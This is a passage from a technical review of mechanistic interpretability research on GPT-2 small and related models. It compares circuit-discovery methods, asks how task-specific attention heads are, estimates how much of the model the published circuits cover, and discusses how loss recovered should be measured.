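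Corrupted prompts could explain this, since patching misses any head that does the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts, as a general head often would. SCA doesn't use corrupted prompts to find its units, so it can pick up such heads. If this explanation is right, counting how often a part recurs across circuits is a poor way to look for universal parts, because patching often misses them.

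We mostly don't know what the nine heads do. *Beyond Patching* associates them with induction and early positional routing, but the link to induction is doubtful. The strongest known induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5 to 7, and the nine don't include either of the IOI circuit's previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

### Later heads that serve fewer tasks

Most of the heads that SCA assigns to a family or a single task are in layers 7 to 11. The table gives the lift for the main groups on six of the 12 tasks.

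| Group | Units | Greater-than | Agreement | Capital to country | IOI | Colored Objects | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.47 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 4.51 |
| Number comparison | 2 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 2.20 |
| Factual recall | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| IOI | 6 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.67 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
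| Random | 22 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.78 | −0.56 | 0.12 | −1.63 |

The number-comparison group consists mainly of heads 9.1 and 10.7. Its lift on greater-than is 0.32, which is 79.5 standard deviations above the random average. This implies a standard deviation of only about 0.004 for random pairs, so almost any pair with an effect would stand out. The nine universal heads have three times the lift on the same task.

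*Beyond Patching* says this pair has no significant effect outside number comparison, but its results table marks several effects as significant, including the −0.50 on IOI. These negative effects are consistent with head 10.7 lowering the logits of words that have already appeared. That hurts performance on IOI and Colored Objects but helps on greater-than, where the repeated start year is a wrong answer. Head 10.7 may therefore not be specific to numbers. Head 9.1 fits the label better, and measuring the two heads separately would settle the question.

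The agreement group also has an effect outside its family, with a larger lift on gender bias than on agreement. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the universal heads also score higher on gender bias. The researchers suggest that the same heads link a subject to its verb and a pronoun to the person it refers to. If so, agreement and pronouns share an operation even though SCA's clustering put them in different families.

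The IOI group is the closest match to a published circuit. The text lists seven heads (the table's count is six), and all except 8.3 are in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. Restricting the model to the group's directions hurts performance on Colored Objects. This is surprising because the IOI and Colored Objects circuits overlap by 78% in GPT-2 medium, though the inhibition heads slightly harmed the colour answers in that model too.

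Head 8.11, which appears in three published lists, isn't specific to the task it is assigned to. SCA assigns it to the capital-to-country task, where its lift is 0.40, but it also has a lift of 0.42 on gender bias and a small positive lift on greater-than. Since it also copies letters in acronyms, it may carry information from one important word in a fairly general way.

### Why are the middle layers nearly empty?

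SCA gives almost no head in layers 3 to 6 a family or task label, so the researchers infer that specialisation in GPT-2 small happens mostly from layer 7 on. The seven published hand-traced circuits contradict this, because they include 14 heads from those layers. Heads 4.11, 5.5, 5.8 and 6.9 each appear in more than one circuit, and the month circuit depends heavily on 4.4.

Part of the conflict comes from the labels, which have no category for a head that serves several unrelated tasks but not all of them. Induction heads are of this kind. Head 5.5 is useful in IOI and greater-than, which belong to different groups, so it is neither universal nor special to one family.

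The labels also depend on the settings. Raising or lowering the threshold for universal units by 20% changes the labels of up to 36 of the 168 units. In an appendix that uses only two families, the default settings label 30 units universal, put 124 in a family and leave 14 mixed. The main results keep only labels that stay the same under four versions of the scheme, so a head may be unlabelled because its label changed between versions, not because it does nothing.

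SCA is also worse at finding these heads. In a ranking of all 144 heads for IOI, judged against the hand-traced circuit, SCA had an average precision of 0.69, while the patching-based methods scored between 0.86 and 0.89. SCA scored lower mainly because it missed the induction and duplicate-token heads. Averaging over paraphrases might contribute, because the induction heads in IOI signal where a name is in the sentence, and paraphrases change the sentence's layout.

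Scoring heads one at a time may be another reason. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. Of the 45 pairs, induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3 had the strongest synergy, meaning together they achieved something neither could alone. A single score for 5.5 can easily understate such a contribution.

Late layers can also look more specialised because they hold the results of what earlier layers computed. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) intervened on heads at the last token of IOI prompts and found that three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough to meet its threshold of 0.9. The best single head reached 0.073 and the best pair 0.466. Three heads are enough at the last token only because other heads had already detected the repeated name at an earlier token.

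Evidence from other models doesn't support the layer-by-layer picture. *Beyond Patching* also applied SCA to Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and found no labelled units in layers 0 to 4. The supposedly universal heads were mostly in layers 9 and 10, and as a group they passed the significance test on almost none of the tasks. The paper attributes this to differences in architecture and training data, and to noisier gradients. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which includes larger Pythia models, looked for heads that recur when the inputs to a task change, and found a different kind of universal core. Previous-token and induction heads were strongly overrepresented in it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the core.

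The nine early heads are the more useful part of the SCA result for GPT-2 small. The gap in the middle layers is probably due more to the method than to the model.

### Removing another task's circuit

Nobody has run a full version of the ablation test across the published GPT-2 small circuits. Li and Subramani ran one on five larger models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

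For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to find the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit is the set of components that are in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
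| Overlap between different tasks' circuits | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own. The circuits still mattered for most tasks, since removing a random set of the same size did less damage. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros raised the gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's only to 1.6 points. RelP, a second scoring method that often selects different components for the same task, gave a gap of 5.4 points.

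Much of the overlap follows from how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. More than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contained 23 of the 26 blocks would share at least 20, giving an overlap of 0.77 or more for any pair of tasks. Few blocks would remain outside the circuit, which also makes a fair random control hard to build.

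The result is therefore less damaging to the published GPT-2 small circuits than it might seem. GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP layers, so a circuit with 10% of the model's components could include all of them. The IOI and agreement circuits avoid this problem because they list only heads. Those heads could still be specific even if the MLP layers they rely on are not.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components within the overlapping circuits. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, counting only components that appeared in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as its own. But the components found only in addition's circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition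 and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks, which is roughly what we would expect of a task-specific circuit.

Neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, except in IOI, where removing them did no damage. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so a task's list of neurons describes only a small part of what happens on any given prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) found a similar pattern in six instruction-following tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons chosen for one task usually helped that task most, but also helped the others somewhat.

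Li and Subramani consider the possibility that low specificity isn't a flaw. Training may favour components that many tasks can use, and applying the same operations to new situations could be part of how a model generalises. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the first token. The other two attended to whatever words mattered for the task, so they look like they do the same job across tasks. It is less clear whether the MLP blocks do, because two tasks can use the same block for entirely different things, and Li and Subramani did not examine what the blocks do.

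The balance between general and specific heads also varies between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested greater-than in three models with about a billion total or active parameters. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attended to the start year lowered accuracy by 68.6 points, and removing other groups made almost no difference. One of those five was also an induction head, so a head can be critical to a task without being specific to it. In OLMo 1B, no removal changed accuracy much. In OLMoE, removing the general previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the heads chosen for the task.

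### Running a task on another task's circuit

Hanna and colleagues ran this second test on GPT-2 small, using automatically found circuits for nine tasks. Every pair of circuits had a node overlap of at least about 0.25. Two random sets would overlap that much if each contained 40% of the nodes, so circuit size could explain some of the overlap. Edge overlap was lower, at 0.05 to 0.15 for most unrelated pairs. When the researchers ran one task on another's circuit, most pairs scored close to zero.

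The exceptions were closely related tasks. The three versions of greater-than had node overlaps of at least 0.6 and ran well on one another's circuits, as did naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital. So GPT-2 small seems to have common parts that nearly every circuit includes, but these parts can't perform a task without others that only related tasks share.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found less transfer even among related tasks. It compared formal tasks, which test knowledge of the language itself, with functional tasks, which use language to do something else. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types. The circuits overlapped little, and most of the overlap was in MLPs.

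Overlap and transfer can give different results, as they do in a comparison of language and arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied ten tasks in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks separate the form of a prompt from what the model has to do with it. For example, given 2 * 1 + 3, the model might have to calculate the result or only write the expression out in words.

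In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in digits had a faithfulness of 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 of the circuit for sums in words, so the form of the numbers evidently made little difference. The next table shows how other circuits performed in the same model, using the top 2.5% of edges. "First step" means naming the part of a sum to calculate first, and "category" means completing a phrase like "roses, and other" with "flower".

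| Circuit | Sums | First step | Agreement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| First step | 0.24 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Category | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits, and the edge overlap between them is low. The table supports this in one direction only. The arithmetic circuit is useless for agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The category circuit scores slightly higher on sums than the agreement circuit.

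Some of this transfer may be an artefact of how the researchers scored answers and set circuit size. All five circuits score at least 0.31 on the first-step task, where the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. When they scored the whole answer, most of the language circuits did worse. The circuit for writing out a sum scored well on calculation partly because the fixed 2.5% of edges included some it didn't need. Its transfer fell when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

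The rest could come from a few edges that matter a great deal to several tasks. Kisako and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence. Counting gives every edge the same weight, so two circuits could share 5% of their edges and still depend on the same critical ones. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to MLP 0 is often crucial, but it counts as only one shared edge.

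## What share of the components does the union of circuits name?

The seven published head lists contain 58 different heads, or 40% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. The same studies point to five of the 12 MLP layers. ACDC's circuits for ten tasks together contain at most about 5% of the model's edges.

### Adding up the heads

IOI and greater-than together contain 31 heads, or 22% of the total. The next table adds the other lists in inventory order.

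| List added | Heads in list | New heads | Running total | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 26 | all 26 | 26 | 18% |
| Greater-than | 7 | 5 (5.1, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1) | 31 | 22% |
| Acronyms | 8 | 2 (1.0, 11.4) | 33 | 23% |
| Verb agreement | 12 | 9 (0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6, 6.0, 9.4, 11.6, 11.7) | 42 | 29% |
| Multiple choice | 2 | 2 (8.1, 10.8) | 44 | 31% |
| Sequences | 23 | 13 (0.5, 1.5, 4.4, 4.10, 5.0, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.2, 7.6, 7.11, 8.9, 9.5) | 57 | 40% |
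| Next day | 2 | 1 (10.3) | 58 | 40% |

The recurrence counts give the same total (39 + 16 + 3).

Whether this curve flattens depends on the order in which the lists are added. Adding the largest lists first makes the union look almost complete after three tasks. Adding the smallest first makes the union grow faster and faster. Averaging over all 5,040 possible orders removes the dependence on order.

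| Number of lists | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 26 | 44 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Average over all orders | 11 | 22 | 31 | 39 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Smallest first | 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 27 | 44 | 58 |

The average curve bends only slightly, and a list added last still adds 5.6 new heads on average, about half its length. The curve would bend somewhat even if the lists overlapped only by chance, because the model has a limited number of heads. Random lists of the same sizes would together contain about 65 different heads, or 64 if each list kept its number of heads in each layer. The real union is only six or seven heads smaller.

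The choice of tasks also affects the curve. Three of the seven lists come from tasks about ordered items, and these lists share some heads. A more varied set of tasks would probably give a larger union. Nearly all the tasks use short, fixed templates, and none involves recalling a fact such as a country's capital.

Chao's estimator, a formula from ecology, gives a rough idea of how many heads further tasks might add. It estimates how many species a set of surveys missed from the number seen in only one survey and the number seen in exactly two. With heads as species and the seven lists as surveys, the estimated total is 58 + (6/7) × 39² / (2 × 16) = 99 heads, or 69% of the model. Ecologists treat the result as a lower bound, but the formula assumes that the surveys are random samples, which these tasks are not.

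The heads in the union are mostly in later layers. Layers 7 to 11 contain 33 of them, out of 60 heads, while layers 0 to 6 contain 25, out of 84. Layer 3 has only one, head 3.0. Path patching probably explains part of this skew, because it starts at the logits and works backwards. The shorter greater-than circuit, for example, stops at layer 5.

### MLP layers and weights

The five MLP layers are 0, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The extended greater-than circuit adds MLP layers 1, 2 and 3 and one new head, 0.3. The three added layers greatly increase the share of weights that the union covers.

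| Unit | In the union | Share | With extended greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 58 of 144 | 40% | 59 (41%) |
| MLP layers | 5 of 12 | 42% | 8 (67%) |
| Weights | 58 × 196,608 + 5 × 4,718,592 = 34,996,224 of 124,439,808 | 28% | 49,348,608 (40%) |
| Edges (ten tasks, ACDC) | at most 1,723 of 32,491 | at most 5.3% | – |

Two-thirds of the weights in the main union belong to its five MLP layers. The embeddings, which hold nearly a third of the model's weights, are not in the union, although every circuit depends on them. Excluding the embeddings from the total raises the union's share of the weights from 28% to 41%.

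Counting whole MLP layers overstates how much of the model researchers have explained, because the evidence sometimes covers only a few neurons in a layer, such as two neurons in MLP 9 for the multiple-choice task.

On the other hand, the IOI and agreement searches left out MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can't do IOI with only the first MLP layer, so a complete IOI circuit would have to include at least some of the others, possibly layers 4 to 7, which are in neither version of the union.

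### The share of edges

Khadka provides the best set of circuits for counting edges, because he ran several methods on the same graph for ten tasks. For ACDC, he tried three thresholds and kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.9. The table also shows the smaller of two EAP-IG circuits and the circuits from a pruning program he trained with reinforcement learning. An asterisk marks circuits that fell short of the target.

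| Task | ACDC | Trained program | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,123 | 1,000 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 464 | 100 |
| Docstring | 502 | 725* | 2,000 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 390 | 100 |
| Verb agreement | 163 | 440 | 700 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 445 | 100 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 290 | 3,000* |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Country's capital | 113* | 650* | 3,000 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 700 | 2,000 |
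| Sum | 1,723 | 5,927 | 14,000 |
| Share of 32,491 edges | 5.3% | 18.2% | 43.1% |

The sums are upper limits on the unions because they count an edge once for every circuit that contains it. The ACDC union has at least 502 edges, the number in its largest circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that most pairs of tasks share few edges, but ten circuits make 45 pairs, so even small overlaps could bring the union well below 1,723.

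The ACDC figure also includes the capitals circuit, which fell short of the target. If a faithful circuit needed the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG used, the ACDC sum would rise to 4,610, or 14% of the graph. Factual recall would then account for most of the total.

The union has 40% of the heads but few of the edges, partly because most edges have at least one end outside the union. The 58 heads and five MLP layers, together with the input and the logits, have 5,291 possible connections among themselves, which is 16% of the graph. ACDC then keeps only the connections that matter for a task. The shares of heads and edges come from unions over different sets of tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

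Including induction could change the edge count a lot. Khadka left it out of his experiments because the candidate set had to grow to about 16,000 edges, half the graph, before it contained a faithful circuit. This is surprising because induction is so well understood at the level of heads and other tasks seem to reuse it.

The 16,000 edges are the search space, though, and the circuit within them could be much smaller. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested a similar task, in which GPT-2 small had to continue repeated lists of names. EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges reached a faithfulness of 0.70 to 0.82. That study scored circuits by logit difference, whereas Khadka compared the model's whole output distribution and aimed for 0.9. Much of the gap between 5% and 50% may therefore come from what each study required the circuit to reproduce.

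### A named head is not an explained head

A head is included in the union if even one study finds a use for it on one kind of prompt. Head 10.2, for instance, is included only as a backup in IOI, and no circuit in the inventory covers its role in processing digits and web addresses. If at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles, as one estimate suggests, most of the 58 heads also have roles that no circuit in the inventory covers.

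Published descriptions can also be too broad. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that works out the roles of components in known circuits, then compared its answers with the original researchers' descriptions. Some disagreements were not caused by agent errors. Earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small model, a previous-token head in IOI. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

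Researchers have described at least one role for 40% of the heads. The share of the heads' behavior that they can explain must be lower, and counting components can't measure it.

### How far could the head count move?

The next table shows how the union changes when the lists change. Each row starts from the 58 heads and makes only the change described.

| Change to the lists | Heads in union | Share |
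|---|---|---|
| Leave out the agreement circuit | 49 | 34% |
| Leave out the IOI backup heads | 52 | 36% |
| No change | 58 | 40% |
| Add heads from an IOI circuit made of learned features | 60 | 42% |
| Add the nine early heads that help on every task | 65 | 45% |
| Add the bracket heads | 66 | 46% |
| Add the pronoun and syllogism circuits | at most 79 | 55% |
| Use the 125-head agreement circuit | at least 128 | 89% |

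The largest change comes from the longer version of Africa's agreement circuit. The length of any list of heads depends partly on the threshold for inclusion. A low threshold can include heads with tiny effects, while a high one can leave out many heads whose small effects add up.

Backup heads could raise or lower the count. Six of the eight in IOI appear in no other list, so leaving out all eight, as Haklay and colleagues do in their version of the circuit, would shrink the union by six. Wang and colleagues found these backups only by knocking out other heads. They suggest that the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model and so would reward it for having replacements. If so, other circuits should have backups too, and a similar search for each task would enlarge the union.

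Different methods can also find different heads for the same task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced IOI through features learned by sparse autoencoders, then matched the features to heads. Seven of its ten heads are in the original circuit. The other three are 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6. The sequence circuits already include 7.6, so the feature-based circuit adds at most two heads to the union. It may add only one, because 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11.

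Patching can also miss general-purpose heads altogether, which may be why seven of the nine early heads are absent from the union.

### Prompts that should break the IOI circuit

In the published account of IOI, the model discards any name that appears twice, which doesn't determine its answer when both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this case by adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. The extra "Mary" clearly makes the model less accurate, but the account can't explain why it still gets most of these prompts right.

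In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of the prompt, and in a harder version also "Mary sat on a bench". They tested the original circuit on both versions, then used path patching to find a new circuit for each. The table gives the logit differences, then the circuit size for each kind of prompt.

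| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | 26 | 110 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 26 | 120 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 26 | 130 |

The original circuit performs better than the full model on both new prompts, so it no longer describes what the model does. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only input token with a path into the duplicate-token heads, and ablation blocks the other tokens. The heads therefore never receive the repeated "Mary", and the circuit can't make the mistake the full model sometimes makes.

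The new circuits use exactly the same 26 heads. They add ten edges for each extra "Mary", which let the duplicate-token and previous-token heads receive that name too. On these prompts, then, the head count doesn't change at all, while the edge count grows by up to 18%. (The study counts edges separately for each token position, so its numbers can't be added to Khadka's.)

The new circuits may be missing some heads, because they reproduce less than 80% of the model's logit difference and the search for them began from the original circuit. But Nainani and colleagues checked for more name movers and found no other head with a large enough effect to include.

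The study also found that head 2.2, which the IOI circuit lists only as a previous-token head, has another role that the standard prompts don't reveal. When both names repeat, it favours whichever comes first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues think this head determines which name the model suppresses. The head was already in the union, so this role adds nothing to the count.

### How stable are the edges?

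Edge lists change much more than head lists when the prompts change. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* used EAP-IG to find circuits for seven variants of IOI in GPT-2 small, keeping the top 5% of edges (about 1,625) in each. If two circuits each have n edges and their Jaccard overlap is J, the second adds n(1 − J)/(1 + J) new edges to the first. The table applies this formula to the study's overlaps.

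| Difference between the two sets of prompts | Average overlap | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people, or extra text | 0.54 | 485 |
| Word order, or active and passive | 0.57 | 445 |
| First names replaced by "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.30 | 875 |
| None (two halves of the same prompts) | 0.58 | 430 |
| Two random sets of edges | 0.03 | 1,540 |

A second sample of the same prompts would add about 430 edges, so most of the growth from rewording IOI is probably noise. The 0.58 overlap is the study's general reference value, and the figure for GPT-2 small could differ somewhat. A union that pools circuits from many prompt sets will still keep growing even when the model's mechanism stays the same.

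When names are replaced with letters, however, the overlap is much lower and each circuit does worse on the other's prompts. On the letter prompts, the name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Some of the new edges probably reflect a real difference in how the model handles the two kinds of prompt.

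For the other variants, a failure to transfer may only mean that the search found a poor circuit. The circuit found on prompts where "John" comes first scored 0.89 on prompts with extra text, while the circuit found on those prompts scored only 0.56. It also outscored the circuits for passive sentences and for three people on their own prompts. If one circuit does better than several others on the tasks they were built for, counting all their edges separately overstates what the model needs.

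The same study looked for a single circuit on an equal mix of IOI prompts and repeated lists of names. With the usual 5% of edges, this circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. About 39% of its edges were only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the list circuit and 27% in both. Each separate circuit must have contained many unnecessary edges, so their union is larger than it needs to be.

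*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a more general argument for shrinking the union. It ran ACDC 75 times on a copying task in five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in their edges, but edges found with one group of words usually helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper concludes that a search picks one of many subgraphs that do the same computation. It recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. Doing this in GPT-2 small would remove much of the noise that accumulates when researchers pool circuits.

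The paper also gives a reason to be careful with lists of heads, because they don't record which connections matter. A common way to test a circuit is to keep every outgoing connection of each of its components, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so it can make a list of heads look more complete than it is.

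## How much of the loss on ordinary text do the circuits account for?

Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers have tested each circuit on its own task, but no published experiment measures how well GPT-2 small predicts ordinary text when the union of its circuits is kept and everything else is ablated. A few related experiments suggest what such a test might find and why the result would be hard to interpret.

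### The baseline decides the score

Loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 small to a loss of 3.134 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. That loss is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 1 in 23.

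Loss recovered places a partial model, or an explanation of a model, on a scale between some baseline and the full model:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss under the explanation) / (baseline loss − full-model loss)

A value of 0 means the explanation predicts no better than the baseline, and 1 means it predicts as well as the full model. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.13 and the explanation 4.5. Both baselines below are reasonable (the 5.5 is invented).

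| Baseline | Its loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens | 10.82 | (10.82 − 4.5) / (10.82 − 3.13) | 82% |
| The model with the relevant parts ablated | 5.5 | (5.5 − 4.5) / (5.5 − 3.13) | 42% |

The explanation is equally good in both rows. It looks better in the first because it is compared with a model that assigns "the" no higher probability than a rare word fragment, and almost any other model predicts text better than that.

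Some baselines are worse than uniform guessing. For example, if the model is fed an unrelated text and its predictions are scored against the original, a confident model will put high probability on wrong answers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) warn in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that even a poor explanation can score close to 100% against such a baseline. They suggest comparing with uniform guessing or with the overall frequency of each answer.

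Averaging can also hide mistakes. If the full model has losses of 2 and 4 on two tokens and the explanation has losses of 4 and 2, both average 3, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss despite getting the loss on each token wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute difference at each token, so their scores are stricter than ordinary loss recovered.

### Keeping the union and ablating the rest

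The missing experiment would keep the embeddings and the 58 heads and five MLP layers in the union, ablate the other 86 heads and seven MLP layers, and run the model on OpenWebText. It would then repeat this with random sets of equal size. The result would depend strongly on several design choices.

One open question is what should replace the output of the ablated parts. Published scores don't carry over to general text because most were measured with replacements averaged over the task's own prompts. In the acronym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, for example, the 136 heads outside the circuit still supplied their average output for an acronym prompt. An average over OpenWebText would remove everything the acronym prompts have in common, so the eight-head circuit might fail even on acronyms. Rerunning each circuit on its own task with general averages would take little compute and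 would show whether this happens before the union is tested.

A bad replacement value can also add to the loss by giving later components misleading input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) addresses this by replacing each ablated component with the constant that makes the remaining model perform best. On IOI and greater-than, sparse circuits accounted for much more of the model's performance under this method than under any other ablation. It was also the only method under which the hand-traced circuits looked close to the best possible for their size. Optimal constants would also give the union its best chance of accounting for the loss on general text. Each random set would need its own optimised constants, or the comparison would favour the union.

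The union could beat most random sets just because it includes MLP 0. GPT-2 small does badly without that layer, and five MLP layers drawn at random from 12 would omit it 58% of the time. A fairer control would always keep MLP 0, choose the other four MLP layers at random from the remaining 11, and match the union's number of heads in each layer.

Even against that control, part of the union's score would probably have little to do with the circuits. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights that could make bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. They trained a mask that switched off individual weights, to match true bigram probabilities while keeping few weights. In every model they tried, performance levelled off at about 10 million non-embedding weights, which would be 12% of those in GPT-2 small. The best GPT-2 small subnetwork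 had a correlation of 0.979 with true bigram predictions, compared with 0.624 for the full model. The first MLP layer contained more of the weights than any other part of the model.

The union includes all of that layer, so it may predict bigrams fairly well whatever its 58 heads do. Predicting bigrams alone can lower a model's loss considerably. When Chang and Bergen trained very sparse subnetworks to imitate the whole of Pythia 1B, the subnetworks behaved more like bigram models than like Pythia. Removing the bigram subnetworks from full models raised the loss drastically, while removing random weights with the same distribution across the model had almost no effect.

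Chang and Bergen therefore suggest starting from a bigram subnetwork and adding known circuits to try to close the gap to the full model. This is the closest published proposal to the union experiment. Its advantage is that the baseline already includes the bigram predictions, so any improvement must come from something else.

### Could the union fail completely?

Ablating a circuit found on one prompt might also affect predictions on other text, judging by one small test. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* used sparse autoencoders to study how GPT-2 small continues "Copyright (C". One chain of features seemed to concern parentheses. Ablating it in a new prompt about the Lisp programming language cut the probability of a closing bracket from 42.2% to almost nothing, whereas ablating a control chain cut it by only 3 percentage points.

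In the reverse test, which kept the chain and ablated every other feature, the model's output was useless. Ablating the chain on hundreds of random snippets from OpenWebText had no clear effect on average. So a circuit can be essential in its own context even if it can't work alone and has no detectable effect on ordinary text. The union is far larger than one chain of features and would keep whole components, so it should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

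Adding up the effects of ablating single heads wouldn't answer the question either, because later components partly compensate for the missing head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds that this happens across the whole training distribution, though the repair is noisy and incomplete. Up to about 30% of it may come from layer norm, which rescales the rest of the residual stream when a head's output is removed. A few MLP neurons, which vary by prompt, do some of the rest. Ablating 86 heads and seven MLP layers at once would remove many of the components that do the repairing, so the loss could rise by much more than the single-head results suggest.

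### From parts that matter to parts that are understood

If the union recovered most of the loss, that would show which parts the model needs on ordinary text, but not that anyone understands them. Keeping a component keeps everything it does, including roles that no circuit covers. For example, keeping all 156 components would recover 100% of the loss without explaining how any of them work.

Measuring how well the kept parts are understood requires replacing each one with its published description. Head 4.11 would always attend to the previous token. An induction head would attend to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and copy it. Where a description doesn't cover the context, the head would contribute only its average output. The loss of this rebuilt model on OpenWebText would measure how much the descriptions explain.

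Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a general way to run this kind of test without writing a program for every part. An explanation implies that some activations could change without affecting the model's behaviour. The test replaces those activations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if a head is supposed to depend only on the previous token, it should work equally well when all the tokens before that one come from a different text.

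Descriptions that hold up on general text are rare. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the best example in GPT-2 small. Its account of head 10.7 explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for OpenWebText, though ablating the whole head changes the loss by only about 0.01. The MLP layers would be harder to replace with their published descriptions. The account of MLP 9 mostly concerns moving from one item in an ordered series to the next, so a replacement that did only this would discard whatever else the layer does.

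Somani has replaced attention heads with short programs in a model of GPT-2 small's size, but only for the task of closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. The circuit runs from the token embedding through MLP 0 and one programmed head to the output. A solver confirmed that the circuit chose the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Somani had changed the model's attention and MLP functions, removed its layer norms and calibrated the programmed head, so the circuit doesn't explain GPT-2 small itself. For a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

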